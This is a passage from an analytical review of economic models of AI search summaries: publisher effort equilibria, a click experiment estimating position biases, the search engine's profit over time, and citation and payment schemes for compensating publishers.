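| 5 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 0.377 to 0.884 | 0.173 to 0.377 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 and 2.1 | 0.231 to 0.642 | 0.176 to 0.205, or 0.607 to 0.642 |

When non-experts' costs are three times as high, a gap separates the two groups' ranges. When they are twice as high, the ranges meet at 0.377 but do not overlap. In the third case, a hybrid equilibrium, non-experts usually write a low-effort page but occasionally try to write one of the best. They avoid the efforts in between, which would cost them a lot and still leave them ranked below many experts. The last four ranks in this example have almost the same position bias, so non-experts have little reason to compete with one another for them. In most of the hybrid cases that Wu and colleagues examined,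 the non-experts' lower range extends up to where the experts' range begins.

Wu and colleagues expect separated equilibria on specialist topics such as advanced mathematics, where experts' and non-experts' costs differ greatly. They expect hybrid equilibria on queries about daily life, where experts cover many topics and non-experts concentrate on a few. Their calculations support the first suggestion better than the second. To ensure hybrid equilibria when calculating the search engine's profit, they set the two groups' cost parameters only 0.5% apart, or 0.05% when seven of the ten publishers were experts. The cost difference between a professional health site and a hobby blog is surely larger. One of their examples reports a hybrid equilibrium for five experts and five non-experts with cost parameters of 1 and 1.5, but its lowest effort is 0.169, whereas the formula for last place gives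 0.2 at those costs. With a single expert, the groups can overlap at much larger cost differences, because no other expert forces the leader to make a high effort. Hybrid equilibria may therefore be less common in ordinary search than Wu and colleagues expect, unless one strong publisher competes with many weaker ones.

The mathematics is also less complete for hybrid equilibria. Wu and colleagues prove that the payoffs of both groups are unique and that a separated equilibrium, when it exists, is the only equilibrium. Their description of hybrid equilibria needs two further assumptions about the shape of the non-experts' payoffs and strategies. Both held in their numerical tests with realistic position biases, but they constructed an extreme example in which one fails.

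The scaling rule still applies to publishers with different costs, provided they share the same β. If everyone multiplies their effort by the same k, the ranking does not change, whatever each publisher's γ. A summary that reduced all position biases in proportion would therefore lower the quality of expert and non-expert pages by the same percentage, and a separated equilibrium would stay separated. An uneven loss of attention could change the form of the equilibrium, for example by making the experts' ranks less valuable while leaving the lower ranks almost unchanged.

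### Whether real publishers choose effort at random

Wu and colleagues interpret the mixed strategy as a pattern across many queries, since editors don't choose at random how much work to put into an article. For example, CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times* have similar production costs but distribute their effort differently over topics, so each ranks first for some queries and lower for others. Under this interpretation, F(x) is the share of an outlet's pages with effort of at most x.

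The interpretation works only if rivals can't predict where an outlet will put its effort. If CNN knew that the BBC would put an effort of 0.4 into a topic, it could choose 0.41 and take first place. A lasting pattern, such as the BBC's strength in British politics, is easier to explain by lower costs on that topic, which would make the publishers unequal. Random effort is more plausible for breaking news, when editors must commit reporters before they know what their competitors will publish.

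Small differences that rivals can't observe could produce the same pattern without any deliberate randomness, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973. Suppose each newspaper knows its own costs exactly but its rivals' costs only roughly. A newspaper that happens to have a reporter with the right contacts puts in a lot of effort, and one whose specialist is on holiday puts in little. Each chooses deliberately, but its choice looks random to the others. As the differences in cost become very small, the distribution of efforts approaches the mixed equilibrium. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* offers another interpretation, in which the spread represents differences between producers rather than changes in one producer's choices.

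Experiments suggest that publishers also react to what they see others do. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews competitions in which people and AI agents revised documents to improve their rank. Less successful competitors tended to copy the top-ranked document, and the documents became more alike. In Wu and colleagues' game, publishers choose without seeing one another's pages, and their efforts stay spread out. The experiments don't test the game directly, since rewording a document takes far less work than reporting a story, but they suggest that real competition may look more like the repeated race between the two publishers than independent random choices. Dekel and colleagues study this kind of adjustment in their model of AI-written answers and consider only equilibria in fixed strategies, in which publishers eventually stop changing their pages.

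There is also a more general reason not to take the random choices literally. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the conventional meaning of "strategy" does not match how game theorists use the word. Rubinstein sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict rather than an attempt to predict behaviour. On this view, the equilibrium explains why equal publishers can't all settle on the same effort, but it does not predict what any one of them will do.

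The average effort of 0.515 in the two-publisher example depends only on the distribution of effort. The figures for the better and the worse page also require the two publishers' efforts to be independent. If each publisher did its best work exactly where the other did its worst, the average effort would be 0.637 for the better page and 0.393 for the worse, instead of 0.597 and 0.433. The top-ranked page would be better even though the publishers did no more work overall. If both publishers put their effort into the same popular stories, the difference between the two pages would shrink.

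## Comparing the search engine's profit before and after the summary

The equilibrium gives publishers' effort for any set of position biases. To calculate the search engine's profit, Wu and colleagues ran an experiment to estimate the position biases with and without an AI summary.

### The click experiment

They built an imitation search engine called Baigle, a blend of Baidu and Google, and recruited 50 participants, who each ran 24 searches. Half of the queries were factual, such as the capital of Kenya or the population of Russia, and half were open-ended, such as how to sleep better or what to consider when buying a first car. The results and summaries came from Google. Participants clicked on the pages they found most suitable and then typed in an answer, which gave them a reason to read with some care.

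Each participant saw three page designs. The first eight searches showed only a list of ten results. The next eight had a summary without citations above the list, and in the last eight the summary cited four pages.

A click shows that the participant examined a result and found it attractive. A missing click is harder to interpret, because the participant may have found the result unattractive or never looked at it. The usual solution is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess and improves it. Suppose the current guess is a position bias of 0.6 for a rank and an attractiveness of 0.5 for the page there. The probability of a click is then 0.3, and the probability of no click is 0.7. The probability that the participant examined the page but found it unattractive is also 0.3, so the algorithm counts each missing click as 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 of an examination. It adds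 these fractions to the clicks to get a new position bias for each rank, updates the attractiveness of each page in a similar way, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Learning to Rank under Multinomial Logit Choice* (2020) proves for a related click model that this kind of alternation leads to the values that best explain the clicks.

Wu and colleagues required each page to have the same attractiveness in all three designs. They estimated the summary's position bias differently, counting a summary as examined if the participant spent at least two seconds on it, clicked on nothing else, or gave an answer that showed signs of it. Participants examined the summary in all but 9 of 800 searches, so its position bias is 0.99.

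| | No summary | Summary without citations | Summary with four citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Tenth result | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Sum over the ten results | 4.66 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| Sum over the four citations | – | – | 1.64 |
| Total for publishers | 4.66 | 3.10 | 3.82 |

The total is the average number of publishers' links that a reader examines per search. A summary without citations lowers it by a third. Adding citations recovers nearly half of that loss but also draws readers away from the list of results, so an uncited publisher is worse off than it would be if the summary had no citations. The fourth citation has a position bias of only 0.15, about the same as the last result on a page without a summary. Wu and colleagues conclude that citing more than four pages may not bring publishers more total attention.

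A summary without citations reduced clicks per search by 35% for open-ended queries, from 2.76 to 1.81, and by 26% for factual ones, from 1.90 to 1.41. One might expect the larger drop for factual queries, where a short answer can replace a click. Wu and colleagues consider the two patterns similar enough to combine.

### How reliable the estimates are

Each design has about 400 searches, enough to show that summaries took clicks from the first result. Its average click rate fell from 78% to 57% when a summary without citations appeared. The click rates for lower ranks are much less certain. When the summary had citations, participants clicked on the tenth result only about eight times in the whole experiment. In the game, the last rank's position bias determines the lowest effort and the payoff of equal publishers, so some of the model's results depend on very few clicks.

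All participants saw the designs in the same order, which Wu and colleagues chose to avoid confusion. Clicks may therefore have dropped partly because people tired of the tasks or learned that the first result was usually enough, not only because of the summary. Fatigue can't explain the whole drop, because clicks rose again in the last eight searches, when the summary had citations. Assigning each participant to a single format avoids the problem. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) did this with two groups, who saw the same information as either AI-written or traditional search results. A notice on the Baigle page also reminded participants which design they were using, which may have encouraged them to behave differently with each one.

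The test pages had no advertisements. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analysed eye movements and clicks from 2,776 Google searches and found that ads received about 16% of clicks in the main column. People looked at 99.7% of the ad carousels at the top of the page, but only 10% of clicks landed on them. Position biases from a page without ads are therefore probably too high for the results, and perhaps for the summary too. The experiment with the test pages also can't show whether a summary makes people more or less likely to click on an ad.

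The participants clicked far more than people normally do. Without a summary, they chose the first result in 71% of factual searches and 86% of open-ended ones. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded a click on any result in only 15% of ordinary visits to Google pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. The instructions to pick suitable pages and write an answer probably explain much of the difference, since people don't usually open two pages to look up a fact such as the capital of Kenya.

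Other experiments have found weaker effects. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries with 30 participants on a social science search engine. They rarely expanded the summaries and clicked on only slightly fewer results when summaries were available. A position bias of 0.99 therefore seems to depend on the layout and on what people are looking for, since researchers usually want the sources themselves. The paper also describes an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues, in which Google's AI Overviews attracted attention but did not affect click rates.

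Clicks also pose a statistical problem because they reveal only the product of position bias and attractiveness. A result with a click rate of 14% could be a good page that few people examine or a poor one that many examine. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that, for a widely used family of click models, the data can separate the two factors only if the same page, or a very similar one, appears at different ranks. Craswell and Taylor met this condition by changing the order of results. In the Baigle experiment, the results for each query were the same in every design, and only the cited pages appeared a second time, inside the summary.

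The comparison between designs is fairly reliable despite this, because it uses the same pages at the same ranks. The comparison between ranks is more doubtful. In the extreme case where all ten pages were equally attractive, the click rates would mean that people examined about 2.9 links per search without a summary and 2.5 with a cited one, instead of 4.7 and 3.8. Publishers would then lose 0.5 examinations per search to the summary, rather than 0.8. Google puts better pages first, so the true figures are probably closer to Wu and colleagues' estimate, but the estimated loss depends on how the algorithm divides the credit for clicks between a page and its rank.

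### Profit in the tested cases

Wu and colleagues put these position biases into their model and compare three levels of profit. W1 is the profit without a summary. W2 is the profit just after the summary appears, when publishers still make their old effort, and W3 is the profit once publishers have reached the new equilibrium. The engine pays publishers nothing in any of the three. (W4, the profit with citations and payments designed to encourage effort, is a matter for the next section.)

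For W2 and W3, the summary cites all ten pages with equal probability and lists them in random order. W3 therefore already includes some compensation for lost traffic, though a bad page gets as much of it as a good one.

The main calculation has seven experts and three non-experts whose costs are twice as high. It covers seven values of β, from 2 to 8, and five summary-quality functions, from h(μ) = μ to the fifth root of μ. In the short run, W2/W1 runs from about 0.8 to 1.05. The summary can therefore reduce profit even before any publisher responds, and does so when it is no better than the average page and effort costs are high. The ratio is higher for more capable summaries. It usually also rises with β, because publishers with lower effort costs write better pages for the summary to draw on. With a very capable summary, however, the ratio sometimes falls at first as β increases, because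 better pages improve the summary only a little but greatly increase the profit without one.

In the long run, W3/W1 ranges from about 0.6 to just below 1. It is below 1 in all 275 combinations that Wu and colleagues tested, including those with ten equal publishers, other numbers of experts, or hybrid equilibria, in which experts' and non-experts' ranges of effort overlap. The long-run loss is smallest when summaries are capable and β is high.

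This result comes from numerical calculations, not a proof. The 275 combinations all use position biases from the same 50 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 275 separate tests would be. Wu and colleagues' numbers also imply that the result fails for large enough β. As β increases without limit, effort below 1 costs almost nothing, and every publisher's effort approaches 1 with or without a summary. Profit then approaches α × 4.66 without a summary and α × (3.82 + 0.99) = α × 4.81 with one, which is 3% more.

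### A case in which the summary pays

The two-publisher example from the previous section shows what determines whether the summary raises or lowers profit. Its numbers are invented, not results from Wu and colleagues. The position biases are 0.8 and 0.4, β is 2 and γ is 1. Profitability α is also 1, so profit equals user welfare. The two publishers together receive an average of 0.650 clicks per search, so W1 = 0.650.

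A summary now reduces both position biases by a quarter, and half of readers examine it, so p0 = 0.5. It is as good as the average page, which has an effort of 0.515. Just after the launch, profit is

W2 = 0.75 × 0.650 + 0.5 × 0.515 = 0.745

which is 15% more than before. Publishers then cut their effort by a quarter. Both the results and the summary lose a quarter of their value, so W3 = 0.75 × 0.745 = 0.559, or 14% less than at the start. The engine gains first and loses later, as Wu and colleagues warn.

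The long-run result is different if nine in ten readers examine the summary. W2 is 0.951 and W3 is 0.713, which is still about 10% above the starting point. The publishers are just as badly off as before and their pages are just as poor, but the summary reaches enough readers to make up for it. The engine breaks even in the long run at p0 ≈ 0.74. If p0 is below about 0.32, the engine loses money from the first day.

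The next table adds two variations. Each change is relative to the profit without a summary at the same β.

| Case | Just after the launch | After publishers adjust |
|---|---|---|
| p0 = 0.5 | +15% | −14% |
| p0 = 0.9 | +46% | +10% |
| p0 = 0.5, with β = 4 | +16% | +5% |
| p0 = 0.5, with h(μ) = √μ | +30% | +4% |

A higher β hardly changes the initial gain, but it turns the long-run loss into a gain because publishers cut their effort by only 9%. A more capable summary raises profit both initially and in the long run, because it starts out better and its quality falls by only 13% when publishers' effort falls by 25%.

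These gains are possible because the summary receives much more attention than it takes from the results. The two publishers lose 0.3 examinations per search, while the summary gets 0.5 or 0.9. In the Baigle experiment, publishers lost 0.84 examinations to a summary with citations, which got 0.99. Most of that loss was also at the top ranks, where the pages are best. These numbers are much less favourable to the summary, which is why Wu and colleagues never find a long-run gain in the cases they test.

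### Benefits that add up over pages

The experiment's results are unfavourable partly because the model adds up benefits across pages and ignores the time a summary saves. Two pages worth 0.5 each therefore count for more than one summary worth 0.7.

This matters more as the list gets longer. Solving the game gives W1 = 2.91 for ten equal publishers with the experiment's position biases, β = 2 and γ = 1, when the citations' attention is divided equally among them. With a summary as good as the average page, W2 is 13% lower than W1 and W3 is 37% lower, near the bottom of the range that Wu and colleagues report for equal publishers. W3 would be 46% lower than W1 if the summary cited nobody, so random citations are not the cause.

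Suppose the summary were perfect whatever publishers did, so that h(μ) = 1 even for the worst pages. The summary would contribute 0.99 to long-run profit and the results about 1.5, for a total still about 15% below W1. The engine would earn less from a reader who got a flawless answer to every question than from one who clicked on three decent pages. With these numbers, the summary cannot raise long-run profit in the model at β = 2, however good the language model is. This result follows from how the model adds up clicks and is not a discovery about search.

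Economists who study search usually model the reader's payoff differently. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) defines it as the value of the best item found minus a penalty for each item inspected. If the penalty is 0.1, two pages worth 0.5 each give a payoff of 0.3, while one summary worth 0.7 gives 0.6. Ma also points out that how far someone reads does not measure satisfaction, since a reader may stop because the first item was excellent or because it was so poor that the rest seemed hopeless. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) discusses research on "good abandonment", in which the results page answers the question and the reader leaves without clicking. Wu and colleagues' formula credits good abandonment only through the summary.

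Replacing the sum can also make the summary look less profitable. Suppose a search counts as one success if the reader finds at least one attractive item, and further items add nothing. In the two-publisher example with p0 = 0.5, the initial gain then shrinks from 15% to 3% and the long-run loss grows from 14% to 18%. With p0 = 0.9, the long-run gain of 10% almost disappears. The additive formula overstates the summary's benefit by giving it full credit for helping readers who would have found a good page anyway, and understates it by ignoring the time a summary saves.

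The time that summaries save readers could still offset the engine's long-run loss. In the additive version with p0 = 0.5, that loss is 0.09 units of welfare per search. Half of readers examine the summary, so the engine would break even if the time saved were worth 0.18 to each of them, a little under a fifth of the value of a click on a page. The time saved would also have to bring in revenue, for instance because satisfied readers search more often.

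Evidence that AI tools save time is mixed, and much of it concerns chatbots rather than summaries above a list of links. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), a small study of students solving academic problems, students took about 19 minutes with only GPT, about 24 with only Google and 30 with both, though those who used both gave the most accurate answers. Schott and colleagues cite two other experiments in which AI tools shortened search tasks, although in one, accuracy fell on difficult items where the AI gave wrong facts. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people choosing a live event searched for longer when they could use only a chat interface, and were less satisfied with both the search and the event they chose. A summary seems more likely to save time when a question has a definite answer than when the reader has to compare options.

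In the Baigle experiment, Wu and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each page. They used these times to decide whether people had examined the summary but did not compare the length of searches with and without a summary, which could have helped here. If the summary counts as one item, participants examined 4.66 items per search without a summary, 4.09 with an uncited one and 4.81 with a cited one. These counts do not suggest that summaries save much effort, though reading one paragraph may take less time than opening a page.

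### Attention that depends on the summary's quality

In the model, position biases stay the same when the summary gets worse. The experiment offers no way to check this because it didn't vary the quality of the summaries.

Suppose, in the two-publisher example, that the summary takes attention from the results in proportion to its quality. At launch, its quality is 0.515 and it takes a quarter of readers' attention, as before. When publishers cut back and the summary gets worse, some readers return to the links. If each publisher ignores its own small effect on the summary, effort settles 20% below its original level instead of 25%. With p0 = 0.5, the long-run loss is 4%, compared with 14% when attention is fixed. The long-run break-even falls from p0 ≈ 0.74 to 0.57.

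Responsive attention lowers the engine's long-run profit when the summary is very capable. With h(μ) = √μ, the summary has a quality of 0.72 at launch, so by the same rule it takes 35% of readers' attention from the links instead of 25%. Publishers eventually reduce their effort by 29%, and the long-run gain of 4% in the table above becomes a loss of 4%, about the same as with the weaker summary.

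| Long-run change in profit, p0 = 0.5 | Fixed attention | Attention depends on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Summary as good as the average page | −14% | −4% |
| More capable summary, h(μ) = √μ | +4% | −4% |

With fixed attention, a better language model is a pure gain for the engine, because it improves the answer without further reducing visits to publishers. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend improving summaries for topics such as entertainment, where they expect payments to have little effect. If better summaries also keep more readers from clicking, the engine may lose much of that gain. The proportional rule is only a guess, and readers may respond more strongly or weakly than it assumes. They may also stop looking at poor summaries, which would lower p0. An experiment could measure both responses by showing different people good and bad summaries of the same pages.

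### How long publishers take to adjust

The model doesn't include the length of time between W2 and W3, but a summary with W3 below W1 can still be a good investment if the early gains last long enough.

In the two-publisher example with p0 = 0.5, the engine gains 0.095 per search at first and loses 0.092 after publishers adjust. Suppose these are yearly profits and the engine has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values profit a year from now at 90% of the same profit today. If publishers keep up their old effort for T years and then all cut back at once, the total effect on the engine is positive when

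0.095 × (1 − 0.9^T) > 0.092 × 0.9^T

This holds if T is greater than about 6.4 years, because the gain and the loss are almost the same size and, at this discount factor, the first six and a half years account for half the value of all future profit. So if publishers take seven years to respond, an engine that launches the summary and never withdraws it gains overall, even though its profit is permanently below the original level after they respond.

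A gradual response gives nearly the same answer. If publishers' effort closes a constant percentage of the remaining gap to its new level each year, the engine gains overall when publishers take more than about 6.4 years to make half of the cut. The result depends heavily on the discount factor: for the engine to gain overall from a sudden cut, the cut must be delayed by about three years at a discount factor of 0.8 and by 13 years at 0.95.

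Publishers differ in how quickly they can change the quality of their content. A freelance writer with a recipe site can stop testing recipes next month, while a newspaper has staff contracts, a reputation to protect and perhaps owners who will accept losses for a time. Articles also keep their value for years on some topics and for only hours on others. A summary could therefore be profitable for questions about history and unprofitable for questions about local news, even if the long-run ratio is the same for both.

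A delay helps the engine more than it helps future readers. In the example, welfare per search eventually falls by 14% whatever the discount factor, and an engine that cares mainly about the next few years has little reason to prevent that. Even a patient engine would do better to collect the early gain and then withdraw the summary or start supporting publishers before the loss arrived. Wu and colleagues' comparison can't show when the engine would need to make that change, or whether publishers that had already laid off their reporters would hire them back.

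## Designing citations and payments for publishers

A search engine that expects a long-run loss from its AI summary can try to restore publishers' incentive to write good pages. Wu and colleagues consider citing publishers' pages in the summary and paying publishers directly. W4 is the engine's profit after publishers have adjusted to both.

### Citations and payments as extra attention

A citation gives a page a second place where readers may notice it. Suppose a page has a position bias of 0.3 in the list, and the summary has one citation, which readers examine with probability 0.4. If the engine cites this page in half of all searches, the page's position bias rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. When a summary has several citations, the model multiplies the probability that each one goes to the page by the probability that readers examine it, and adds all these products to the page's position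 bias in the list.

Paying a publisher has the same effect on its choices as raising its position bias, because the payment rate ci is added to the position bias pi. A publisher with a position bias of 0.3 and a payment rate of 0.2 makes the same choices as one with a position bias of 0.5 and no payment.

A payment costs the engine money, while a citation is free and also shows the page to more readers. If the engine replaces part of a payment with an equal gain in position bias, effort doesn't change, and profit rises by (α + 1) times the amount replaced times the average effort at that rank. With α = 3 and an average effort of 0.6, replacing 0.1 of the payment rate adds 4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 to profit. The engine should therefore use citations first and payments for whatever incentive is still missing. Citations can't provide all the incentive, because they also draw readers away from the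 list.

In the two-publisher example from the previous section, with p0 = 0.5, the engine now pays the first-ranked publisher 0.25 per unit of effort and the other nothing.

| | Mean effort | User welfare | Payments | Profit if α = 1 | Profit divided by α if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0.515 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Summary, no payments | 0.386 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
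| Summary with payments | 0.525 | 0.766 | 0.157 | 0.609 | 0.688 |

Pages end up slightly better than before the summary. With α = 1, the engine's profit is highest at a rate of about 0.25, but it is still 6% below its original level. With α = 2, the same payments are half as large a share of revenue, and profit is 6% above the original level.

The publishers gain nothing from the payment because they spend all of it competing for first place. Equal publishers always earn what last place would earn, so their payoff stays at the lower level to which the summary reduced it. Wu and colleagues call the payment compensation, but in their model it raises quality and doesn't make up for equal publishers' losses.

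### Which ranks to pay

Wu and colleagues conclude that when publishers are equal and β is at least 2, the engine should pay the same rate at every rank except the last. They argue that each increase in a rate brings less extra effort than the one before, while the engine pays for all of a publisher's effort, not only the extra part. Several moderate rates therefore tend to work better than one very high rate.

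Paying the last-ranked publisher is usually a waste. It reduces what publishers gain from a higher rank and raises every publisher's payoff at the engine's expense. In the standard contest with fixed prizes, a payment for last place never induces effort, but here it can because the payment grows with effort. For example, with two publishers, position biases of 0.7 and 0.1, α = 1 and β = 2, the best rate for last place is about 0.025. In tests with position biases from the click experiment, Wu and colleagues always found a best rate of zero.

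However, equal rates can't be best for every α. The proof treats the upper ranks as interchangeable, but an engine with a high α earns more from good pages at the top, where more readers see them. In a calculation with the experiment's position biases, ten equal publishers, β = 2, γ = 3, α = 5 and a summary as good as the average page, rates that fall from about 1.9 at the top to 0.7 at rank nine bring roughly 5% more profit than the best equal rate. This advantage disappears at α = 1, the only value at which Wu and colleagues ran their own numerical tests of the payment pattern. Equal rates are still a reasonable simplification, since the loss is small.

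When experts' and non-experts' ranges of effort don't overlap, each group competes only for its own ranks, and the same reasoning gives one rate per group. Ideally, the engine would pay nothing for the last expert rank, but rates can't rise further down the list, so that rank gets the non-experts' rate. The experts' rate is usually higher. For five experts and five non-experts whose costs are twice as high, with α = 3 and β = 2, the reported best rates are 0.88 for experts and 0.06 for non-experts. With β = 4, they are only 0.10 and 0.02. The engine needs to know how many experts there are but not who they are, because it pays by rank and experts occupy the top ranks.

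### Which pages to cite

The best citation rule is hard to calculate because, with ten results and four citations, the engine must choose 40 probabilities. Wu and colleagues propose a simpler rule, "uniform but last", which copies the pattern of the payments. The engine never cites the last result, and every other rank gains the same amount of position bias.

Three publishers and one citation are enough for an example. The position biases with a summary are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A citation would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, since many readers would have looked at the top result anyway. The probabilities of citing them, q1 and q2, must satisfy

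q1 × 0.1 = q2 × 0.3 and q1 + q2 = 1

so q1 = 0.75 and q2 = 0.25. Each of the two ranks gains 0.075, and the position biases become 0.575, 0.375 and 0.1. The top result gets most of the citations because each one does less for it. If the publishers are equal, with β = 2 and γ = 1, mean effort rises by 18%, from 0.289 to 0.340.

For experts and non-experts, the "two-part but last" rule sets one gain in position bias for the expert ranks above the last expert rank and a smaller gain for the ranks below, again leaving out the last result. The gains have the same ratio as the payment rates, so if the experts' rate is three times the non-experts', their gain is also three times as large.

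Wu and colleagues prove that both rules raise profit compared with a summary without citations, although the proof for the two-group case assumes that the groups' efforts stay separate. The proofs also assume that an uncited page keeps all the attention it would get if nobody were cited, but in the click experiment it lost some. Four citations can still give each of the first nine results the same gain, about 0.09, if the engine cites the first result in 88% of searches and the sixth in 28%, but the last result loses 0.06. With β = 2, equal publishers' payoff depends on the square of the last position bias, so it would be 86% lower than without a summary. The exact figure depends on the few clicks that the tenth result received, but it is clear that a citation rule can improve page quality and still lower publishers' profits.

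### Profit with citations and payments

Wu and colleagues report the ratio W4/(αW1), with α included because they measure W1 in units of user welfare. In every case they tested, citations and payments raise long-run profit. The ratio is above 1 in most cases, meaning the engine earns more than it did without a summary, but it falls below 1 when α is small. For ten equal publishers with β = 2 and a summary as good as the average page, their profit figures imply ratios of about 0.76, 1.10 and 1.50 for α = 1, 3 and 5. When β is large, publishers already make a lot of effort, so the best payments are tiny and the ratio stays close to W3/W1. The gain is larger when more of the publishers are experts.

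The largest reported gains need correcting because they imply efforts above the maximum of 1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the highest effort is only slightly less than p1 + c1, and the reported payment rates go up to 0.92. The reported profit for the best possible citations at α = 5 is 26.0, but the engine would earn only 5 × (3.82 + 0.99) = 24.05 if all the pages and the summary were perfect and it paid nothing. The ratios can still be right for topics where effort costs more. With β = 2 and a summary as good as the average page, a higher γ reduces all efforts and profits in the same proportion, so a ratio of 1.50 is possible once γ is about 2. Large gains from payments therefore require pages that start out far from perfect.

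In all the cases tested, the simple citation rules achieve at least 61% of the maximum gain in profit, and often more than 80%. These shares may understate the rules' performance, because Wu and colleagues compare the rules with an upper limit that may be out of reach for any real set of citations. But they also measure the gain from a low baseline, which assumes that citations draw readers away from the list without sending any of them to the publishers. Random citations are a more natural baseline. With ten equal publishers, α = 1, β = 2 and a summary as good as the average page, random citations give a profit of about 1.83, "uniform but last" gives 2.23 and the upper limit is 3.05. Measured from random citations, the rule achieves about a third of the maximum gain.

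### Whether an engine can pay for effort

To pay per unit of effort, the engine has to measure effort. In the model, it can infer effort from clicks, so it could pay per click. A page at rank i with effort x and position bias pi gets x·pi clicks, so a rate of ci per unit of effort equals ci/pi per click. Equal rates per unit of effort therefore mean very unequal payments per click. At a rate of 0.25, a first result with a position bias of 0.84 gets 0.30 per click, while a ninth result with a position bias of 0.22 gets 1.14. The ninth result's payment is more than the publisher earns from the visit itself, and would strongly tempt the publisher to generate fake clicks or write misleading headlines. Publishers that depend on advertising already have these incentives, but payments add to them.

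Paying for each page's contribution to the summary would avoid the problem of headlines, but the contribution is hard to calculate. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, by Chaimanowong (2026), reviews the main method, the Shapley value, which averages the difference a source makes over all combinations of the other sources. For AI training data, this often means retraining the model many times, so it is practical only for a few large suppliers. A summary needs no retraining, but ten pages still have 1,024 combinations, and a search engine would have to repeat the calculation for an enormous number of queries. It would probably use a simpler approximation, such as how closely the summary's wording matches the page. Publishers could then earn more by writing sentences that a language model is likely to reuse.

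Payment by volume is the simplest scheme and the easiest to exploit. Chaimanowong points out that a platform that can't recognize AI-written content may end up paying people to submit large amounts of it. In Chaimanowong's model, creators either make something by hand at a cost or use AI for free, and the platform can't tell which. A suitable payment scheme still leads to more valuable handmade work and raises the platform's profit. This result assumes that the topic of AI output is random, so creators can't aim it at the kinds of content that pay best, but a web publisher can ask a modern language model for an article on any topic.

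### When publishers can refuse to share

Wu and colleagues assume that the engine may use every page. Keinan and Ben-Porat let creators decide, which on the web depends on the opt-out rules. Each creator chooses a quality xi and a sharing level si between 0 (the platform's AI may use nothing) and 1 (it may use everything). The AI's quality is Q = a·S, where S is the total quality that creators share and a measures how well the AI uses it. Human and AI content then divide the platform's traffic in proportion to quality. The platform returns a share ρ of the AI's revenue to the creators, in proportion to the quality each has shared. A creator's payoff is

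T·xi/(X + Q) + ρ·T·Q/(X + Q)·(xi·si/S) − cost of xi

where T is total traffic and X the total quality of human content. The first term is revenue from the creator's own visitors, and the second is the creator's part of the AI revenue. The platform keeps the remaining (1 − ρ)·T·Q/(X + Q).

Sharing earns a creator a payment but strengthens the AI, which competes with the creator. For a given quality, sharing is profitable if ρ is greater than xi/(X + a·S′), where S′ is the quality that the other creators share. Small creators therefore agree more easily than large ones. If nobody shares yet, a newspaper that supplies 40% of all quality needs a ρ above 0.4, while a hobby site that supplies 1% needs a ρ just above 0.01. Each creator who agrees makes the AI stronger and lowers the threshold for everyone else, so a few small sites can lead others to agree in turn.

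The cascade can leave all creators worse off. The next table shows one creator's revenue as a percentage of the total when ten creators have the same quality, a is 0.5 and ρ is 0.12.

| | The other nine withhold | The other nine share |
|---|---|---|
| This creator shares | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| This creator withholds | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The creators face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by sharing whatever the others do, yet everyone earns 7.1% if all share and 10% if nobody does. With quality and traffic fixed, the creators get back to 10% only if ρ = 1, which leaves the platform nothing. In the main model, traffic depends only on human content. If the AI also attracted new visitors, a smaller ρ could be enough.

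Keinan and Ben-Porat focus on the full-sharing equilibrium, in which all creators share everything and none would gain by changing quality, sharing or both. This equilibrium can't exist at ρ = 0, because sharing then only helps a competitor. At ρ = 1, it is the only equilibrium in fixed strategies. For a common family of cost functions, it exists at any positive ρ if there are enough creators, because one creator's refusal to share then does little to weaken the AI.

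A revenue share high enough to win publishers' consent may be far too low to maintain quality. When equal creators all share their content, the AI multiplies the revenue from a given quality by (1 + ρa)/(1 + a), which is 0.71 in the example. With the default values for costs and traffic in Keinan and Ben-Porat's simulations, quality is then 39% lower than on a platform without AI. A higher ρ raises quality and brings more traffic, but the platform keeps a smaller part of the revenue. In the simulations, a more powerful AI lowers the share needed for consent and raises the share most profitable for the platform. A search engine that pays only enough to keep publishers from refusing may therefore earn less in the long run than if it paid more.

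### Citation rules and stability

Publishers can also respond to citations by rewriting their pages. In the model by Dekel and colleagues, publishers weigh the cost of rewriting against a citation score, which can be read as the chance of being cited first. Publishers take turns making any change that improves their own payoff, and Dekel and colleagues study whether they eventually stop.

That depends on how sharply the rule rewards the page closest to the answer. If the closest page gets the whole score, a tiny change can win or lose everything, and there may be no set of pages at which everyone is content. A smoother rule called softmax gives every page some score and the closer ones more, but Dekel and colleagues construct cases in which publishers keep changing their pages forever. Only a linear rule guarantees that they settle:

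score = 1/n + m × (average distance of the other pages from the answer − this page's distance)

With five publishers and m = 1/5, a page at distance 0.1 whose rivals are at 0.3 on average has a score of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The proof relies on a single quantity, called a potential. When one publisher makes a change, the potential changes by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff. The potential has a maximum, so publishers who make changes only for a gain above some minimum must eventually stop. This guarantee holds only if the answer draws on every publisher's page. Real search systems retrieve a few pages out of millions, so a small change can replace one selected page with another.

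Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers 500 times for each setting. With the winner-takes-all rule, the publishers almost never settled. With the softmax rule, they always settled when the answer used all five pages, although this wasn't guaranteed, and settled less often when it used fewer.

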